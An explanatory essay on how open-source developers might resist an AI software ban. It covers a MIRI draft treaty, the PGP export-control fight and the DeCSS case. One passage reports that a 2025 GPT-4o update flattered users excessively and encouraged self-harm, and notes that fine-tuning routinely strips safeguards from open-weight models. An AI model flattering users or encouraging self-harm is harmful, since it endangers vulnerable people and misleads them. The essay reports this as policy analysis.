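# How open-source developers would resist a ban on AI software, and what that would do to the ban's legitimacy

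## What a ban on AI software would forbid, and the ways developers can respond

An AI software ban is a law against publishing, sharing, possessing or running specified AI models, code or research. Some supporters fear that criminals will use freely available models for hacking or weapons. Some American politicians object to the popularity of Chinese models that anyone can download. The most far-reaching proposals aim to halt the development of any AI that could escape human control. All of these bans would affect open-source developers, who publish software for others to read, change and share. Many of these developers are volunteers, they cooperate across borders, and some have fought governments over published code since the early 1990s. How they would react to a ban, and whether their reaction would make the public less willing to accept it, depends a good deal on which acts it forbids.

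### Code, weights and training runs

An AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called model weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of advanced models, defines them as the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves by adjusting how much it attends to different parts of its input. Developers write training code and run it on an enormous quantity of text or images, and the code adjusts the weights step by step until the model predicts the data well. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with this file and enough hardware can run the model without asking its maker.

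Many companies keep the file on their own servers and let customers use the model over the internet. By contrast, anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. People often loosely call such models "open source", although most of these releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Outsiders can therefore run and modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

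Developers cannot recall model weights once they have published them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it kept on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights, and users were downloading them more than three million times a month when the paper was written. If a website stops offering a model, the model becomes much harder to get, but people keep the copies they already have. Developers cannot rely on safeguards inside the model either, because users can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new data.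 The paper reports that people have already done this with thousands of open-weight text models.

A law against releasing weights can stop the next model, but banning possession means dealing with files on private disks. A possession ban would also need a rule for models derived from the banned ones. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, written in 2026 against proposals to bar Chinese models from the United States, raises the difficult cases of an American company running a banned model on its own machines, an American startup that has improved one, and a derivative hosted in Europe.

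Publishing training code differs from publishing weights because people can read code, and American courts have given it some protection as speech. People can't read weights, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether they count as speech under American law. Weights are also large files that most people get from a handful of intermediaries, such as Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, so a state could put pressure on those intermediaries. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Training a new model is even less like speech. At the frontier it takes thousands of specialised chips and as much power as an industrial plant, which makes it the easiest of these activities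 for a government to find.

### A worked example: the MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with commentary, that shows what a ban on both research and software might contain. Its authors work on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to end in human extinction. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other states would join. It would have no end date, and the authors think the halt might last decades. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist today.

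The main limits count arithmetic. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single calculation on a chip, and the total number of FLOP spent on training is a rough measure of how capable the model will be. The draft's other unit is the H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. For a developer the main provisions come to this:

| Activity | Treatment in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with less than 10²² FLOP | Free of reporting and approval |
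| Training or fine-tuning with more than 10²² FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors; only methods on an approved list |
| Fine-tuning an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Owning a cluster above 16 H100s or their equivalent | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |
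| Publishing, hosting, teaching or funding prohibited research | Prohibited |
| Running or sharing weights released earlier | No article forbids it |

The agreement's technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

The limit on training compute is lower than the amount used to train some models the public already has. By the paper's estimates, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴. Users could keep both models, but nobody could lawfully train a successor at that scale without a special exception.

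The limit on chips is meant to spare hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, it would reach 10²³, the cap on fine-tuning, in about 73 days. The owner of a lawful, unmonitored cluster therefore could not train a frontier model in any practical time, but could fine-tune an old one past the cap. The draft depends on the owner's willingness to obey that rule.

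Article VIII restricts research that would greatly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI, sharply cut the computing power needed to build it, or improve AI chips. It also restricts methods for training a model across many scattered computers, a field that attracts open-source groups because they rarely own a large data centre. A division of the technical body would class each restricted topic as controlled, meaning subject to monitoring, or prohibited. Paragraph 4 bars states from assisting or sharing prohibited research, "including by funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing", or supplying controlled tools. Hosting would cover intermediaries such as code repositories, and publishing would cover a developer who posted training code containing a prohibited method.

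If delay would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body may change the limits of restricted research immediately. After thirty days, the change needs the consent of a council that initially consists of the United States and China. A program that was lawful when a maintainer uploaded it could therefore be forbidden the next month.

Chips are easier to monitor than research, but Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well, though they call doing so "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their reason is that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year as algorithms improve. If that continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and they consider monitoring those computers both doubtful in practice and morally undesirable. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the same reason and grants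 that software is "considerably harder to monitor and regulate than nukes". The argument is coherent even if one disputes the danger, because a ban on large training runs alone would weaken every year.

A treaty binds states, so developers would meet these rules as national law. Each state would have to set up an agency and enact penalties severe enough to deter violations. The proposal cites the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which provided fines and imprisonment for disclosing nuclear secrets, and suggests in a footnote that states might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. It also cites the American export controls that restricted encryption until 1996. That precedent is unlikely to win over programmers, who tend to remember those controls as a fight they won.

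None of the fifteen articles forbids releasing weights as such. According to the commentary on Article IV, it is not feasible to stop people from using models already in circulation, but it is feasible to stop them from making large modifications to those models. Open-weight development would still be severely affected, because there would be no new frontier weights to release. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, a blog widely read among people who worry about AI risk, similarly says that a few safety proposals are incompatible with open weights but that their backers treat this as collateral damage rather than the aim, though that distinction may matter little to a developer whose project has to stop.

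### Compliance and five kinds of resistance

Some developers would comply because they agree with the ban, generally obey the law, or fear prison. Others could resist in at least five ways.

- Lawful opposition means letters, lobbying, lawsuits and public campaigns. In July 2026 the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies signed a letter against restricting open models, as the Atlantic Council recounts.
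- A lawful workaround reaches the forbidden result by a route that the rule leaves legal. In the 1990s the publishers of PGP, an encryption program, exported its source code as a printed book.
- Withdrawal means stopping a project, moving it abroad or barring users from a jurisdiction. Debian, a volunteer-made operating system, for years kept its encryption software on servers outside the United States to stay clear of American export rules.
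- Open disobedience means breaking a rule publicly, as a protest, under one's own name or a known project's. Alexandra Elbakyan runs Sci-Hub, a website that gives away copyrighted research papers, under her own name and in defiance of American court judgments.
- Quiet evasion means breaking a rule without announcing it. Internet users in China do this when they run unapproved software to reach blocked websites.

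These categories overlap somewhat. Debian's foreign servers, for example, were both a withdrawal from American soil and a way around the rule. But the line between legal and illegal responses is clear enough. Opposition, workarounds and withdrawal break no law, and they are most of what people mean when they report that developers are "resisting" a regulation. A headline about an open-source revolt may refer only to a petition and a changed licence.

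Each response also causes a different problem for the state. A workaround can defeat the purpose of a ban without breaking it, and the remedy is better drafting. Withdrawal may be what the legislators wanted, unless the project continues in another country. Open disobedience means that prosecutors face a named defendant in front of an audience, and some of it may meet the further conditions that philosophers set for civil disobedience. Quiet evasion is hard even to count. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. If the estimate spans a tenfold range for physical objects that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, copied files would probably be much harder to count.

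The MIRI draft would remove several legal ways to avoid a ban. Its definition of AI is deliberately broad, because a ban on machine learning alone might push researchers towards new methods it doesn't cover. Paragraph 4 of Article VIII lists many acts so that it covers projects that split their work between countries. The agreement is meant to have worldwide membership, with states outside it cut off from AI chips, which would leave developers few places to move to. Earlier software restrictions were national and left such options open. A developer who objected to this ban would have fewer choices between obeying under protest and breaking the law.

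### Where the hostility to bans on code comes from

Programmers objected to controls on software long before anyone could download an AI model. The journalist Steven Levy gave the best-known description of this attitude in *Hackers* (1984), a history that begins with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1960. "Hacker" there means an enthusiastic and inventive programmer, not a criminal. Levy inferred an unwritten code from their habits and called it the hacker ethic. It held that access to computers should be unlimited, information should be free, and people should mistrust authority and promote decentralisation. A ban on AI software would conflict with each of these principles.

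Richard Stallman, a programmer at the same university, turned part of this ethic into a movement. In 1983 he announced a project to write an operating system that everyone could share, and he later defined free software by the freedoms it gives its users: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, and to pass on copies, modified or not. The first freedom is awkward for regulators because under it a developer may not restrict what users do with a program, however unpleasant the use. The case for open weights borrows from the same tradition. Astral Codex Ten, whose author says he is neutral on the question, describes open weights as the only way an AI can truly be its user's property, rather than a service that a company lends on its own terms.

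The cypherpunks, a loose group that formed in California in 1992, added a theory of why bans would fail. They wanted everyone to have strong encryption as a defence against surveillance. Eric Hughes, one of the founders, wrote in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993) that the group would write and publish such software whether or not others approved, and that they knew "software can't be destroyed and that a widely dispersed system can't be shut down". Casper and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about weights that people have already downloaded. The argument does not apply to training, which needs scarce chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity.

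The anthropologist Gabriella Coleman studied how ordinary developers came to hold such views. She did fieldwork in the early 2000s, much of it around San Francisco and among Debian's volunteers, and published the results in an article, *Code Is Speech* (2009), and a book, *Coding Freedom* (2013). The developers she studied had taught themselves a good deal of copyright and constitutional law, partly because they had to choose licences for their software. Many believed that source code is a form of speech, so banning a program is censorship. On her account, this belief spread and hardened between 1999 and 2003, partly because companies and prosecutors were pursuing programmers over software that unlocked DVDs and electronic books. Developers responded by protesting and by rewriting code as poetry to show that it was speech.

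How well this describes the people who release AI models is uncertain. Coleman's fieldwork is about two decades old and concerns volunteers. Companies such as OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI now supply much of the open weights, and they have commercial reasons both to publish and to obey a ban. The ethic probably better describes the many people who modify and share the models afterwards.

### Legitimacy

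Legitimacy here means people's belief that a rule and its makers are entitled to be obeyed, apart from fear of punishment. This sociological sense of the word goes back to Max Weber. Philosophers also ask whether a rule deserves obedience whatever people think. The answers can differ, since the people bound by a ban might reject a justified one or accept an unjustified one.

People can accept a law as legitimate even if they dislike it, as most do with taxes. A developer's conduct is also an unreliable sign of whether he considers a ban legitimate. Two developers might both delete the files when a ban passes, one because he accepts the state's authority despite having signed every letter against the ban, and the other, who never objected, only because he fears prison.

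The MIRI draft depends more than its inspectors and thresholds suggest on people seeing the ban as legitimate. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview and track. Hugging Face had eight million users in April 2025, too many for any agency to follow individually, and the draft does not require that. It relies partly on social pressure, on the ground that "most researchers want to be law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens", and on whistleblowers to report hidden chips and secret projects. People report violations of a rule when they think the rule is right, or at least that its makers had the authority to impose it.

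## PGP: the encryption source code printed as a book

The American encryption controls that the MIRI draft cites as a precedent date from the Cold War. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. After the Second World War, governments and armies were its main buyers, so American officials put it on the Munitions List of military goods that cannot be exported without a State Department licence.

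Computers then made encryption useful to everyone else. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain why munitions rules suited ordinary software badly. An exporter needed a separate licence for each sale, and approval took weeks or months. The exporter also had to name the final customer, which companies that sold through resellers often couldn't do. Officials could refuse a licence even if the buyer could get an equivalent product from another country. Charles Arthur reported in *The Independent* in 1996 that breaking the rules carried up to 51 months in prison.

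The rules depended largely on key length, because each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possibilities an eavesdropper has to try. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed to quickly approve certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about a month. No law limited the use of strong encryption inside the United States, but the controls also weakened the products sold there. A typical computer company made more than half its sales abroad and saw little reason to build a second, stronger version for customers at home.

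### The 1991 release and the investigation

Philip Zimmermann, a Colorado programmer with no previous standing in cryptography, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) for free in June 1991. The program encrypts e-mail by a method that lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. A Senate crime bill that year contained a non-binding resolution that makers of communications equipment should leave the government a way to read messages. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a sworn statement for a later lawsuit, he recalled wanting Americans to have cryptography "before it became illegal to use it" and giving the program away "to inoculate the body politic".

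The resolution failed soon afterwards, so the ban he feared never came. The prospect of one had been enough to make him publish.

Publishing PGP within the United States was legal, but somebody posted it to Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups, and copies spread abroad. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reports that Zimmermann always maintained he had not put it on the Internet himself. His lawyer, Philip Dubois, told reporters that Zimmermann had given the program to friends and never exported it intentionally, though The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* also quotes him calling the release "a political statement". No court had decided whether posting a file on an American computer that foreigners could reach was an export. The 1991 release is therefore hard to class as open disobedience, because although Zimmermann published under his own name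 and hoped the program would spread, he denied exporting it intentionally, which was the one act the law clearly forbade.

The Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years. In November 1994 its officers stopped him at Dulles airport, near Washington, and questioned him without a lawyer, though he repeatedly asked for one. Other people behind PGP stayed out of public view. Dubois never named a second suspect in the case, and Zimmermann left Hal Finney, an American volunteer who had worked on the program, out of his published thanks because he thought it was unsafe to name him.

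On 11 January 1996 prosecutors closed the investigation without charges and declined to give reasons, so the explanations that follow are inferences. Dubois (1996), in *News Release*, guessed that Zimmermann might have broken no law, or that the government might have feared a ruling that an Internet posting is not an export. The government might also have feared that a court would strike down the export law, or wanted to avoid a public argument about privacy. Diffie and Landau suspect that a book published in 1995, discussed next, had made the case untenable.

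The decision did not change the law. The prosecutor, William Keane, warned people against "concluding the Internet is now free for export", according to *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped* (McCullagh, 1996), a post to the cypherpunks' mailing list. Simson Garfinkel, who had written a guide to PGP, told AP (1996) that officials wanted to avoid the bad publicity of a trial while keeping everyone else scared.

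The investigation probably helped PGP spread. Zimmermann thought the program's "forbidden" flavour had made it more popular, and that reporters took up his case because they saw a risk to their own electronic publishing. He had an interest in believing this, but by his account PGP was the worldwide standard for encrypting e-mail by 1996.

### The first book and the rule about paper

In March 1995 MIT Press published *PGP: Source Code and Internals* for $55. The book contained PGP's complete source code, the text that a compiler turns into a working program, printed in a typeface that both people and scanners could read.

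In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) openly explained the strategy. The State Department had already allowed the export of *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that includes encryption code, and it would be "politically difficult" to forbid the export of a book that anyone could find in a library. On 24 January 1995, MIT Press asked the department to confirm that the PGP book was exempt from export controls. It later wrote again, saying it would publish unless the department answered within ten days. The department still hadn't answered when Zimmermann made his declaration in 1996. He had heard informally that the State Department, the Commerce Department and the NSA couldn't agree on an answer.

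Either answer would have been awkward. Philip Karn, an engineer, had applied to export a floppy disk with essentially the same code that Schneier's book contained, and officials had ruled that the disk was a defence article. If they also banned the book, they would have to defend censorship of print in court. If they exempted it, they would concede that a foreigner could get everything on the disk by scanning the book. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sponsored a lawsuit against the controls, thought the government was cautious because it was being sued. Its chapter *Scanning the Source Code* says, "Judges understand books."

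In November 1996, President Clinton ordered that all encryption not designed for military use be moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods (Federal Register, 1996). The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put the order into effect on 30 December. A note to the new rule exempted printed source code from control, but not the same code on a diskette or CD-ROM. A subscriber to the cypherpunks' list, in *Re: Crypto Rules* (1996), found it "curious that they're still making this distinction". According to the EFF, officials also reserved the option of regulating books later.

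Exporting a book of source code was thus a lawful workaround, and after December 1996 the exemption was in writing. The workaround also depended on the program being short enough to print, and the weights of a large AI model are too long for that.

### How the 1997 export worked

Zimmermann's new company, PGP Inc., published the source code of PGP 5.0 in June 1997. *PGP 5.0 source available (but not online yet)* (Goldberg, 1997) lists five volumes of code common to all computers for $94, three Windows 95 volumes for $57 and four Macintosh volumes for $82.

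The company printed the code in OCR-B, a typeface made for optical character recognition (OCR), so that software could convert images of the pages into text. It also printed checksums, short codes calculated from the characters they accompany. If the software misread a character, the checksum calculated from the scanned text would not match the printed one, and the proofreader would know where to look.

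Accounts of the shipping differ. Hoffman (2020), in *The History of Code is Free Speech*, says the company first placed copies in California bookshops, hoping that one of them would send the set overseas. This took too long, so Gene Hoffman, a manager there, packed a FedEx box and gave it to a man known as Lucky Green at a cypherpunk meeting, and Green shipped it. The Commerce Department soon called. The company's lawyer told the developers to take their computers home each night in case of a raid, and two weeks later an official told him that selling a book was legal.

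Ståle Schumacher, the Norwegian who ran PGP's international website, gave a different account at the time. He wrote that he and other activists had bought the books, and The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* quotes him as writing that "Phil Zimmermann and PGP, Inc. have no part in this". The two men may have been describing different copies. Schumacher also had a reason to keep an American company out of the story while its legal position was uncertain.

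Once the books were in Europe, activists scanned the pages and ran them through OCR software. They recruited proofreaders outside the United States and gave each 100 pages. Green (1997), in *Re: New PGP signatures*, told volunteers that they didn't need a scanner, only a computer that could run the error-checking programs. The EFF later printed a simple version of these programs. It compared each line with its checksum, opened a text editor at any line that failed, and started again once the proofreader had corrected it.

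The work was tedious. *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997), an account by one of the proofreaders, describes OCR software designed for ordinary prose, which turned the programmers' abbreviation "cfb" into "cib". It also misread some checksums. On lines that mixed tabs with spaces, nobody could tell from the paper how many spaces there were. Programmers' comments, which have no effect on how the code runs, took up perhaps 30 per cent of the effort. Some printed pages went missing, so for part of the time the volunteers had nothing to check against.

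They finished in August at Hacking in Progress, an open-air festival in the Netherlands. Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008), a blog post by the cryptographer Ian Grigg, describes up to about twenty people working for two days on the last unscanned and broken pages. They uploaded the result at about three in the morning. PGP 5.0i was the first version of PGP that was entirely legal to use outside the United States.

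The project claimed 12 volumes, over 6,000 pages, more than 70 people from all over Europe and over 1,000 hours. These figures are roughly consistent. Goldberg's three sets total 12 volumes, or about 500 pages per volume. Seventy people with 100 pages each would cover 7,000 pages, more than the whole set, and 1,000 hours is about 14 hours per person and 10 minutes per page. The proofreader put the number of volunteers at about 80. Grigg says the festival dealt with the last 1 per cent of the work, which would be about 60 pages, yet twenty people needed two days for it. Either the percentage is imprecise or those pages were by far the worst.

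The next version gives the second explanation some support. *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading* (Camphausen 1998), published in January 1998, reproduces a letter from Teun Nijssen of Tilburg University, who had scanned and corrected PGP 5.5 with Schumacher over the Christmas holidays. Nijssen calls one file of binary data "the true horror of PGP 5.0". Scanning and correcting the printed code, a lawful workaround, had occupied some 70 volunteers in the summer, but for version 5.5 the two men did it in roughly 100 hours. They scanned about 10,000 pages at just under 30 seconds each, including some 3,000 that they had to redo, and corrected 5,000, so correction cannot have averaged much more than a minute or two per page. Nijssen credited an automatic page feeder, clearer fonts, visible marks for tabs and repeated spaces, and a better repair program.

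The books did little to make PGP available to foreigners, who already had it. MIT offered the program for download to Americans only, but The Irish Times reported that this version had turned up on a Dutch server, presumably through an illegal export, before volunteers finished scanning the books. The volunteers' weeks of work produced a copy that a foreign company or university could use without worrying about how it had left the United States.

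### Provocation, evasion and compliance

Some programmers wanted to be caught, or at least to make the rules look silly. In 1995 Adam Back, a British cryptographer, compressed RSA, a widely used encryption method, into a few lines of the programming language Perl. People put these lines in their e-mail signatures and printed them on T-shirts, with a warning that the shirt was a munition and must not be shown to foreigners. An American who sent such an e-mail abroad, usually under his own name, was sending encryption source code in electronic form, which officials claimed to control. The T-shirt was printed matter, so it became much safer once the rules exempted paper. Prosecutors seem never to have charged anyone over the e-mails or the T-shirts.

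Diffie and Landau write that most researchers ignored the law, and that few people who put encryption source code on websites complied with it.

Most companies obeyed the export controls. Sameer Parekh, who ran a security company called C2Net, hired a development team outside the United States, which was partly withdrawal and partly a lawful workaround. By his account, which Grigg quotes, most other firms "opted to sell broken products to their overseas customers". In the late 1990s, 95 per cent of connections using SSL, the protocol that protects web shopping, could use only weak 512-bit RSA keys, according to *The sins of the 90s* (2024), a post on the cr.yp.to blog by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein. RSA keys have to be far longer than the keys in the 40-bit deal because the mathematics behind them is different. The controls were therefore working on mass-market software throughout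 the years when activists were mocking them.

Individuals with something to lose also complied. In 1995 Lawrence Miller, a graduate student at George Washington University, wrote a course project that managed PGP keys but did not encrypt anything itself. About 70 per cent of his classmates were foreign nationals, and he feared that showing them the code might count as export. According to *Declaration of Lawrence Miller*, he gave his professor the draft in a sealed envelope with a legal warning on both sides. The State Department's answer to their enquiry was too vague to rely on. Miller took an incomplete grade, and two American students reviewed the project the following spring instead.

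### What brought about the relaxation

The PGP 5.0 books could not have taken encryption off the Munitions List, because Clinton's order came in November 1996 and the new rule the following month, about half a year before PGP Inc. printed them. Some participants still believe that the book defeated the controls. Hoffman follows his story of the FedEx box with "Thus ended export controls on cryptography", and says encryption came off the list a few months after the Commerce Department dropped its enquiry. Muffett, in *The PGPi scanning project*, makes the more modest claim that global access to strong cryptography would not be where it is today without the 1997 project, which is hard to reconcile with the copy on the Dutch server.

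Encryption exports were still restricted after the move to the Commerce Department. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001) describes how the government then loosened the rules. At first, exporters could ship 56-bit products only if they promised to develop a key recovery system, which would let the authorities obtain the keys. The government dropped that condition for 56-bit keys in 1998, but this was a small concession, because by 1999 the EFF had shown that it could break such a key in under 23 hours. In September 1999 the government announced a much larger change, allowing exports of any key length to most customers after a technical review. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) made this law in January, with special provisions for freely published source code.

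The evidence that commercial and congressional pressure loosened the export controls on encryption is stronger than the evidence that the book did. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* describes a sustained effort by industry groups, privacy advocates and technologists. From 1996 members of Congress introduced bills to loosen the controls, the best known being the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act. In 1999 SAFE passed all five House committees with jurisdiction, though two of them rewrote it to be much more restrictive. The government announced its own relaxation before the full House could vote. Diffie and Landau read this as a capitulation that spared the administration a binding law. Vice President Al Gore, who made the announcement, was also running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support.

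The lobbyists' best argument was foreign competition. Rachel Chalmers, reporting on the September announcement, called the ban a bonanza for technology firms in Australia, Ireland and Israel. A second Senate bill, its sponsors explained at a hearing, would have allowed the export of any American product whose strength foreign products already matched. Competition also explains the clearest case of cause and effect in these events. In June 2000 European ministers announced free trade in encryption among the EU's members and several partner countries, and on 17 July the Clinton administration adopted a similar policy.

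Bernstein's lawsuit is a more plausible cause of the relaxation than the book, though its effect is hard to isolate. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he sued for the right to publish an encryption algorithm online without a licence. He won in the district court in 1996 and before a federal appeals court in May 1999, four months before the government announced the relaxation. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government argued that its new regulations had made the dispute moot. Diffie and Landau think officials were glad to avoid a Supreme Court ruling that the controls on source code were unconstitutional. The timing and the special treatment of published source code both fit this explanation. However, the suit cannot explain the freedom given to companies selling finished products, which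 had no comparable claim to be speech.

Open-source developers also weakened export controls in a way that had little to do with protest. Diffie and Landau argue that the controls assumed a finished product from an identifiable manufacturer, but open-source software came from loose groups of programmers in many countries. If an American operating system was exported without encryption, foreign programmers could easily add it, provided they had the source code. This made the controls less useful to the government as they were becoming more expensive for industry.

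The military had its own reason to give way. It wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, and manufacturers would not build strong security into products they couldn't export.

The PGP books made it easy to explain why it was absurd to control a disk but exempt a printout of its contents, and they may have helped to end the Zimmermann investigation. Diffie and Landau say that the absurdity of the controls, together with the danger to electronic commerce, moved members of Congress to act, but they don't include the books when they list the forces behind the relaxation.

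### A tactical retreat?

Grigg concludes that the government won strategically. He calls the relaxation "a tactical withdrawal from ground that wasn't sustainable". By his account, the cypherpunks scattered once they had no clear enemy, many projects moved back to the United States, "where control was found by other means", and the software industry went back to careless security.

Some of the contemporary evidence supports him. Chalmers reported that when the government announced the change, John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defence, said the defence and intelligence agencies had written its first draft. The administration promised the Defense Department $500 million for new surveillance techniques. Exporters would have to report who had bought their products and submit the products for a technical review, which gave the NSA a chance to examine them. Hamre had good reason to present a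 forced concession as his own plan, but the conditions were real. eWeek's *Crypto Headache* (2001) found companies still struggling with the approval process more than a year later, and encryption for national communications networks, which the NSA most wanted to read, remained under tighter control. Bernstein also quotes a 2010 intelligence presentation, which Edward Snowden later leaked, according to which the NSA had spent the previous decade on an aggressive effort to break common Internet encryption.

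The rest of Grigg's account is weaker. Bernstein points out that the NSA had undermined encryption long before 2000, for instance by secretly buying Crypto AG, a maker of cipher machines, with the CIA in 1970. The agency had used such attacks alongside export controls for decades, so they did not replace the controls. A commenter on Grigg's post, James Donald, attributes the end of the cypherpunk movement to its tools being too difficult for ordinary people to use. And if 95 per cent of protected web connections had to use weak keys before the change, ending that requirement was a practical gain for anyone who shopped or banked online, whatever the NSA planned to do next.

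Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, which runs an encrypted messaging service, has criticised the outcome for a different reason. She argued in a 2024 talk that the campaigners had given up privacy to win encryption, because strong encryption made online commerce possible and so opened the way to mass surveillance by companies. Bernstein replied that Amazon's revenue had already grown from under $16 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, while export controls were still in force. He seems to be right on the narrow point that online commerce didn't need the controls to be relaxed.

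After January 2000, a programmer who posted encryption source code on the web no longer needed a licence but still had to notify the Bureau of Export Administration. Diffie and Landau thought that even this requirement might be an unconstitutional restraint on publication, and that it served little purpose, since the intelligence agencies presumably watched the web anyway.

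## DeCSS and youtube-dl: code republished after copyright takedowns

In January 2000, American officials stopped requiring export licences for published encryption code. That month, eight film studios sued a hacker magazine under the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) for publishing a program that removed encryption.

### The ban on circumvention tools

Copyright law already punished unlawful copying, but Congress feared that digital copying was too quick for that to be enough, so it also protected the digital locks on copyrighted works. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* gives the text of section 1201, which bans both circumvention and tools for it. Circumvention means decrypting or otherwise bypassing a lock without the copyright owner's permission. Under the tool ban, nobody may make, offer to the public or "traffic in" a technology if its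 main purpose is circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if its distributor markets it for circumvention. A developer can be liable even if nobody ever uses the tool to copy a film unlawfully.

According to the Copyright Alliance's *Anti-Circumvention of Technological Protection Measures*, rights holders want such a broad rule because they will release valuable works online only if the law protects the digital locks on them.

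The statute has narrow exceptions for security testing, encryption research and making programs work together. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can also exempt users whom its ban on circumvention would keep from lawful uses of a work. The Librarian's exemptions cover only the act of circumvention, so an exempt user may have no lawful way to get the necessary tool from somebody else.

Rights holders can sue for an injunction and for damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act or offer. Criminal penalties, up to five years in prison for a first offence, apply only to people who act wilfully and for commercial or financial gain. A volunteer who gives code away therefore risks a lawsuit but not prison, so defiance is less risky than it would be under the penalties proposed in the MIRI draft.

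### DeCSS and the suit against 2600

Film studios began selling DVDs in 1997 and encrypted them with the Content Scramble System (CSS). Only licensed players had the keys to decrypt a film, and no licensed player ran on Linux, a free operating system. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by their online pseudonyms extracted the keys from a licensed player. They used the keys to write DeCSS, a program that decrypted a DVD and saved the film as an ordinary file that other software could play or copy.

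Johansen said he wanted to build a DVD player for Linux. The trial judge in New York doubted this, partly because DeCSS ran only on Windows. Johansen said that Linux could not yet read the file system used on DVDs, so he had to decrypt the film on a Windows machine first.

Eric Corley, the publisher of *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, put DeCSS on the magazine's website in November 1999 at the end of an article about it. He argued that a journalist has to show his evidence. Hundreds of other sites posted the program at about the same time. The studios sent many of them letters demanding that they remove it, and a number refused, according to the Second Circuit Court of Appeals (2001).

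On 20 January 2000 Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered Corley to take DeCSS down. Corley obeyed, but he kept a list of links to other sites that offered it, which grew to nearly 500 by July, and urged readers to post copies. He called this "electronic civil disobedience", but that overstated it, because nobody claimed that the links violated the letter of the order. Linking was closer to a lawful workaround until August 2000, when Kaplan ruled that linking to a circumvention tool in order to spread it also counts as trafficking.

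Kaplan explained that ruling in his opinion for the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000). The studios had conceded that they knew of no specific instance of anyone decrypting a film with DeCSS and sending it over the Internet. Their expert did find a stranger in a chat room who swapped a pirated copy of *The Matrix* for one of *Sleepless in Seattle*, which took about six hours. Kaplan thought the threat of harm was enough. He compared DeCSS to a bank vault's combination printed in a national newspaper, saying the bank would have to reprogram the lock even if no thief had used the combination.

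Corley's lawyers also argued that an injunction was futile because DeCSS was already all over the Internet. Kaplan admitted that this had troubled him, but he reasoned that accepting the argument would give anyone facing an injunction a reason to persuade others to break the law too. He wrote that a court can stop a man from burning a pasture even if a wildfire is already heading for it. He also took the copying campaign as a sign that Corley would violate the law again unless a permanent order stopped him. Mass republication had therefore made it easier for the studios to get their injunction.

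### The gallery of descramblers

David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified for Corley at the trial. His website, the Gallery of CSS Descramblers, collected as many versions of the decryption method as people could devise, including the source code in the programming language C and a photograph of a T-shirt with the code on the back. *DeCSS in English* (The Perl Journal, 2000) presented the method as English sentences, which a script had generated from the C code. Another script could turn such sentences back into C.

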